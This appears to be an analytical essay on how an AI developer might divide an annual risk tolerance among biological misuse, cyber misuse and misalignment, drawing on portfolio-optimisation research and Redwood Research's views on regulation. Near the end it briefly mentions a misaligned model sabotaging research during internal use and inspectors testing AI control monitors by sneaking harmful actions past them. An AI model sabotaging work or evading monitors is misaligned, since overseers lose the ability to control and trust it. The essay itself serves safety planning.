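Dividing the tolerance equally takes about 12% more work than the most efficient division. Nearly three-quarters of the work goes to reducing misalignment risk, which must fall by a factor of nine. With equal shares and only 163 staff-years, the developer ends up with 1.22% risk instead of 1%, so a poor division can increase risk as well as cost.

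Proportional shares do a little better than equal shares, partly by luck. In this example, misalignment has both the highest baseline and the greatest difficulty, so a rule based only on baselines gives the largest share to the right threat. If the developer overestimated the misalignment baseline tenfold, at 30%, the rule would give misalignment 0.91% and leave 0.03% for cyber misuse. The division would then take 49 more staff-years than the one requiring the least work, instead of 17 more.

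The benefit-led split saves 21 staff-years on cyber misuse and 7 on biological misuse, compared with the split that needs the fewest staff-years overall. But it adds 66 on misalignment, because the company has given its hardest threat a smaller share of the risk tolerance to leave more for its most profitable product. The extra freedom in coding might still be worth more than the net increase of 38 staff-years, but that is a commercial judgement.

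### Paying for a reserve

If the developer reserves 20% of its tolerance and keeps the shares proportional to difficulty, the shares fall to 0.08%, 0.24% and 0.48%. Every team must then cut its risk by a further factor of 1.25, which adds 100 × ln(1.25), or 22 staff-years, to the developer's total. A 30% reserve adds 36 staff-years. An 80% reserve, which NASA's guidance suggests for new technology under heavy time pressure, adds 161 and almost doubles the total.

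The extra work is the same under every rule, provided the developer shrinks all the shares by the same factor. Biological and cyber misuse are easier to reduce, but taking the whole 20% reserve from them would halve their shares and require 28 extra staff-years, 6 more than shrinking all three shares.

A 20% reserve adds about as much staff time as choosing equal shares over the shares that need the least. With 183 staff-years, the developer could have equal shares and no reserve, or shares proportional to difficulty and a reserve of about 18%. Here, equal shares use up the staff time that would have gone toward protection against unidentified dangers, though they may look more cautious because they require no estimate of difficulty.

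### The cost of choosing the wrong shares

A general formula gives the extra cost of any division. Let C be the total difficulty, p the fraction of that difficulty belonging to one threat model, and s the fraction of the tolerance it receives. The cheapest division sets s equal to p for every threat model. For any other division, the developer pays an extra

C × the sum of p × ln(p/s)

staff-years, with the sum taken over the threat models. The formula comes from subtracting the cheapest cost from the actual cost, threat by threat. The baselines cancel, and so does the size of the tolerance. Information theorists call the sum the relative entropy of p and s. It is zero when the two sets of fractions match and positive otherwise.

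For equal shares, the sum is 0.1 × ln(0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.9) + 0.6 × ln(1.8), or about 0.2. Multiplying by 100 gives the 20 staff-years in the table.

The formula also gives the worst case for each division. Suppose the developer knows that the total difficulty is 100 but not how it splits among the threats. A division requires the most extra work when all the difficulty lies in the threat with the smallest share, s, and the extra work is then C × ln(1/s). With n threats, the smallest share can't be larger than 1/n, so equal shares have the smallest possible worst case, C × ln(n). For three threats this is 110 staff-years. The worst case is 161 for the benefit-led split, 179 for proportional shares, and 230 for the shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6%, where it would happen if biological misuse accounted for all the difficulty.

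Few developers are that ignorant, but better-informed ones could still make serious mistakes. Suppose this one mixes up the difficulties of biological misuse and misalignment, so it allots 0.6% to biological misuse and 0.1% to misalignment. The misalignment team must then cut its risk thirtyfold, and the total work comes to 252 staff-years. That is 90 more than under the division that requires the least work and 69 more than under equal shares.

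Smaller errors add much less work. If the developer thought misalignment's difficulty was 120 when it was 60, the division would take about 5 more staff-years than necessary. If it thought the difficulty was 30, the division would take 6 more. With the other two difficulties right, the estimate for misalignment would have to be nearly four times too low or four times too high before equal shares took less work. So a developer that ranks the difficulties correctly and gets their sizes roughly right does better using its estimates than using equal shares.

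The same arithmetic applies if the misalignment team deliberately doubles its reported difficulty. Its share rises to 0.75% and its work falls by 13 staff-years, while the other two teams must do 19 more.

The developer could also compromise by setting the shares halfway between an equal split and its best estimate of the cheapest split, which would give about 0.22%, 0.32% and 0.47%.

| Division | Staff-years if the estimates are right | Staff-years if the two difficulties are swapped |
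|---|---|---|
| Fully trust the estimates | 163 | 252 |
| Halfway | 168 | 207 |
| Equal shares | 183 | 183 |

Of these three, full trust has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a swap is below about 11%, the halfway division if it is between about 11% and 37%, and equal shares if it is above about 37%.

### What investors found when they tried to optimise

Investors face a similar choice between equal shares and shares based on estimates, and they have decades of monthly data to compare the two. In theory, an investor should choose the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. The simple alternative is to split the money equally among N assets, which finance researchers call the 1/N rule.

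DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with the 1/N rule on seven datasets. They had each model estimate its inputs from past data, then judged it on later returns. No model consistently beat the 1/N rule at earning return for the risk taken or at limiting trading. The researchers concluded that errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimising.

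An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), illustrates the problem with two assets that have the same risk and the same expected return of 8%, so the best split is half and half. The two move almost exactly together, so if an investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9%, the standard model recommends putting 635% of the money into that asset and betting 535% against the other. The draft also calculates from American stock data that the standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights on 25 assets, and more than 6,000 on 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

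DeMiguel and colleagues proposed the 1/N rule as a benchmark that more complicated rules should have to beat, not as a recommended investment strategy. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023 and again found no strategy that beat it on every dataset and measure, though more strategies won on some of them. On one set of American sector portfolios, the best mix chosen with hindsight earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as equal weights, but the mix an investor would have chosen from past data earned about a third less than equal weights. As *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out, equal weights can beat the estimated best portfolio while being far from the true best one.

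*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the earlier studies had given the models bad inputs. Forecasting each asset's return from a short run of recent results often produces implausible expectations, such as cash beating shares for years because it has just done so. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios beat equal weights out of sample. Kritzman and colleagues (2025) restated the argument and added that preferring equal weights implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly found that investors with only modest forecasting ability gained substantially from optimising.

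The developer's problem differs from the investor's in ways that favour using estimates. A share of the risk tolerance can't be negative, so a small error can't produce anything like the 635% position. DeMiguel and colleagues found that banning bets against an asset greatly reduced trading and slightly improved returns. They also expected optimising to do better with few assets, and the developer has only three threat models. But they expected it to need a long record and a large true gain, and the developer has almost no record for misalignment and only a modest gain in the example.

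The two groups mainly disagree about where the estimates come from. If a developer estimated difficulty from one year's staff records, it would repeat the mistake that Kritzman and colleagues describe, because a lucky year would make a hard problem look easy. A rough judgement that misalignment is several times harder than biological misuse may be more useful than a precise figure from such a short record.

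Equal weights have a theoretical defence that closely resembles the worst-case result for shares. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) imagine an investor who has a best guess about future returns but doesn't trust it. The investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk across all possibilities within some distance of the guess. The extra risk that a wrong guess can cause is smallest when the weights are equal. As the distance grows, this extra risk outweighs the risk calculated from the guess, and the best portfolio moves toward equal weights.

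Investors have had some success with mixtures, which let them trust their estimates only in part. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, combined equal weights (1/N) with more sophisticated rules, and the combinations beat 1/N in most of their tests. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give a formula for calculating from data how far a mixture should lean toward equal weights. They used it to combine forecasts of American share returns. One month ahead, the mixture did better than equal weights or optimised weights alone. One or two years ahead, versions of the optimised weights did best, and the formula leaned less toward equal weights.

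The formula requires a record of past errors, which a developer lacks, but the developer can still follow its principle by starting with nearly equal shares and moving toward shares based on difficulty as it completes and records more safety work.

### If the cost curve is wrong

All the figures so far assume constant returns, meaning each factor of e costs as much as the one before. The dike model that Kind used for the whole of the Netherlands drops that assumption in two ways. Each project has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how much higher the dike becomes, and each heightening costs more than the last. Safety work on AI probably has both features. A filter for biological questions needs rules, training data and a team before it stops any attackers, and developers block the easiest attacks first.

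When reducing a risk has a high fixed cost, small adjustments to the shares may not be worth making. If the cyber team needs a new monitoring system to get its risk below 0.4%, and that system would cut the risk to 0.1%, a share of 0.3% is not a useful target. The developer should compare the total cost of stopping at 0.4% with that of going to 0.1%, and give any tolerance the team doesn't use to another threat.

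The formula also changes when each further reduction in risk takes more work than the last. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that in a field with many separate problems of very different difficulty, each doubling of resources tends to produce the same benefit, because people solve the easy problems first and the next batch of equal value takes about twice as much work. If we measure the benefit of safety research in halvings of risk, a developer might need c staff-years to halve a risk, 2c for the next halving and 4c for the one after that.

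On that curve, total work is lowest when each share is proportional to the square root of difficulty times baseline. That gives about 0.19% to biological misuse, 0.23% to cyber misuse and 0.57% to misalignment, and takes 446 staff-years. Equal shares take 590. Shares proportional to baselines, which ignore difficulty, take 500, as do the earlier shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6%, which ignore baselines. The best division therefore depends on baselines once returns diminish this quickly. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and research on misalignment is arguably still near the beginning.

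The example also assumes that every share is below its baseline. Suppose the cyber baseline were 0.2% instead of 1%. A cyber share of 0.3% would then require no work and leave 0.1 percentage points unused. The developer should instead set the cyber share at 0.2%, which also requires no work, and divide the other 0.8% between biological misuse and misalignment in proportion to their difficulties, which gives 0.11% and 0.69%. This saves about 9 staff-years. A developer using the formula therefore has to check each share against its baseline and redo the division if one is too large.

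Finally, the cost curve treats the threats separately, though some measures reduce several risks at once. If better security cut all three risks by a fifth, it would be worth 22 staff-years to this developer, because it would replace the separate work of cutting each risk by a factor of 1.25. The misalignment team would value it at 13 staff-years, the cyber team at 7 and the biological team at 2. No single team would spend 22 staff-years on it, so someone has to add up the benefits across the company.

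### When one threat is very hard to reduce

Suppose misalignment's difficulty is 600 instead of 60. The division that takes the least work then gives misalignment 94% of the tolerance and biological misuse 0.016%. The developer must cut the risk from biological misuse 128-fold, but the risk from misalignment, which is the largest, only about threefold. This division takes 838 staff-years in total, compared with 1,369 for equal shares.

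The saving is large, but nearly all the developer's remaining risk now comes from the threat it understands least. If the true misalignment baseline were three times the estimate, the same work would leave a total risk of 2.9%, compared with 1.7% under equal shares. The calculation treats a percentage point of misalignment risk as interchangeable with a percentage point of biological risk, even though the misalignment estimate is much less reliable.

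A ceiling on each share limits this problem. With difficulties of 10, 30 and 60, capping every share at 0.5% moves a tenth of a percentage point from misalignment to the other two threat models and adds only 2 staff-years of work. If the developer had mistakenly swapped its difficulty estimates for biological misuse and misalignment, the same ceiling would save 18 staff-years. When misalignment's difficulty is 600, however, the ceiling raises the total from 838 to 1,132 staff-years, and the developer may not have enough staff.

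It could then withhold the model, or some uses of it, instead of trying to make it safer. Buck Shlegeris discusses this option in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. He uses "safety budget" to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. Ordinary safeguards use relatively little of that budget, while refusing to train or deploy a model whose risks the developer can't mitigate uses a lot.

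Withholding can go into the same calculation as any other measure. Suppose that two-thirds of the misalignment risk comes from letting the model work for days without supervision. Banning that use would cut the baseline from 3% to 1%. The ban replaces 66 staff-years of research if misalignment's difficulty is 60, and 659 if it is 600. The developer should ban the use if the income and research lost to the ban are worth less than the staff-years it replaces.

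Delaying release has a similar effect. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, releasing the model three months late cuts all three baselines by a quarter and saves 29 staff-years in the original example. The saving is smaller if the company uses the model internally during those months, because a misaligned model could sabotage research even before release.

Withholding may also be the only option. If research could not reduce the risk from misalignment below 2%, no division of a 1% tolerance would work, and the developer would have to change what the model is allowed to do.

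### Specialists who cannot change fields

The division that uses the fewest staff-years puts 30 on biological misuse, 36 on cyber misuse and 97 on misalignment. Suppose the developer has the required 163 specialists for the year, but 60 work on biological misuse, 60 on cyber misuse and 43 on misalignment, and none can change fields. The first two teams would reduce biological misuse risk to 0.005% and cyber misuse risk to 0.14%, both well within their shares. Misalignment risk would stay at about 1.5%, and the total would be 1.6%.

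The number of researchers the developer must hire depends on how it divides its risk tolerance. If it holds misalignment to a 0.6% share, it must hire 54. If it lets misalignment use what the other two teams have left over, the share rises to 0.86% and it must hire only 32. Staff who can't change teams will be there that year whatever the shares, so using their work requires no extra hiring. The division that requires the least hiring in a single year therefore depends on which people the company already has, and only a longer plan can set the shares solely by how hard each risk is to reduce.

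If the developer lets the share rise now and keeps adjusting the shares to fit its present staff, it will never hire the people it lacks, and misalignment will keep the largest share because the team has always been too small. The developer could prevent this by publishing the long-term shares next to the temporary ones, with a date by which the two should match.

### Why developers may not buy the cheapest safety

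Every calculation above assumes that the developer wants the most risk reduction for its money. Redwood Research describes two situations in which that is a fair assumption. In one, the developer is worried about AI risk but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total cost, and the people pressing for them choose which ones. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. They know the company well enough to ask for the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost, and to notice whether the company carries them out.

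The assumption fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its own staff will choose the measures that do so most cheaply, and these may have little to do with risk. Outside assessors must focus on points they can justify to their audience. Legislators who require particular safeguards must choose them in advance, favour ones that inspectors can verify, and expect companies to lobby for changes. Shlegeris thinks these cases may well be more important than the efficient ones.

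Outside pressure could easily produce the developer with 60 specialists on each kind of misuse and 43 on misalignment. Officials and journalists can understand a model that helps someone make a virus, and can ask to see the filter that stops it. Research on misalignment gives them less to inspect. If the company had hired to satisfy them, it would use the same 163 staff-years as the smallest plan that meets its tolerance, but end up with 60% more risk than that tolerance allows. Outside pressure could also improve the division. For instance, it could make a coding company that had given cyber misuse 0.6% take its other risks more seriously.

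In principle, a regulator could limit total risk instead of choosing safeguards. Shlegeris agrees that an annual percentage limit on the AI takeover risk a company imposes would lead companies to make efficient choices. Under a 1% limit, the developer in the example would have its own incentive to find the shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6%, and the regulator would not need to know any of the difficulties.

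But Shlegeris thinks such a rule is implausible, because companies will probably impose a risk of 10% or 20% a year, and governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact limit. Those figures are much higher than the estimates the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a global catastrophe from AI. The argument still applies at lower levels of risk, because it depends on officials and companies disagreeing about how large the risk is.

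Shlegeris expects that if regulators do set a limit, the problem will be flawed company risk assessments rather than a limit that is too loose. The developer in this example would have a strong incentive to understate its risk. If it reported a misalignment baseline of 1% instead of 3%, it could cut 66 staff-years from its plan and its reported total risk would still be 1%, but its real misalignment risk would be 1.8% instead of 0.6%.

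For this reason, Shlegeris favours safety measures that outsiders can evaluate and that still work when the company carrying them out is not especially sincere. The usual example is AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be misaligned. An inspector could count how many of a model's actions the developer monitors and try to sneak a harmful one past the monitors, but could not use similar checks to confirm that research had made the model's aims safe. A developer that expects outsiders to judge how it divides its risk tolerance may therefore choose a control measure over research that it estimates would be cheaper.
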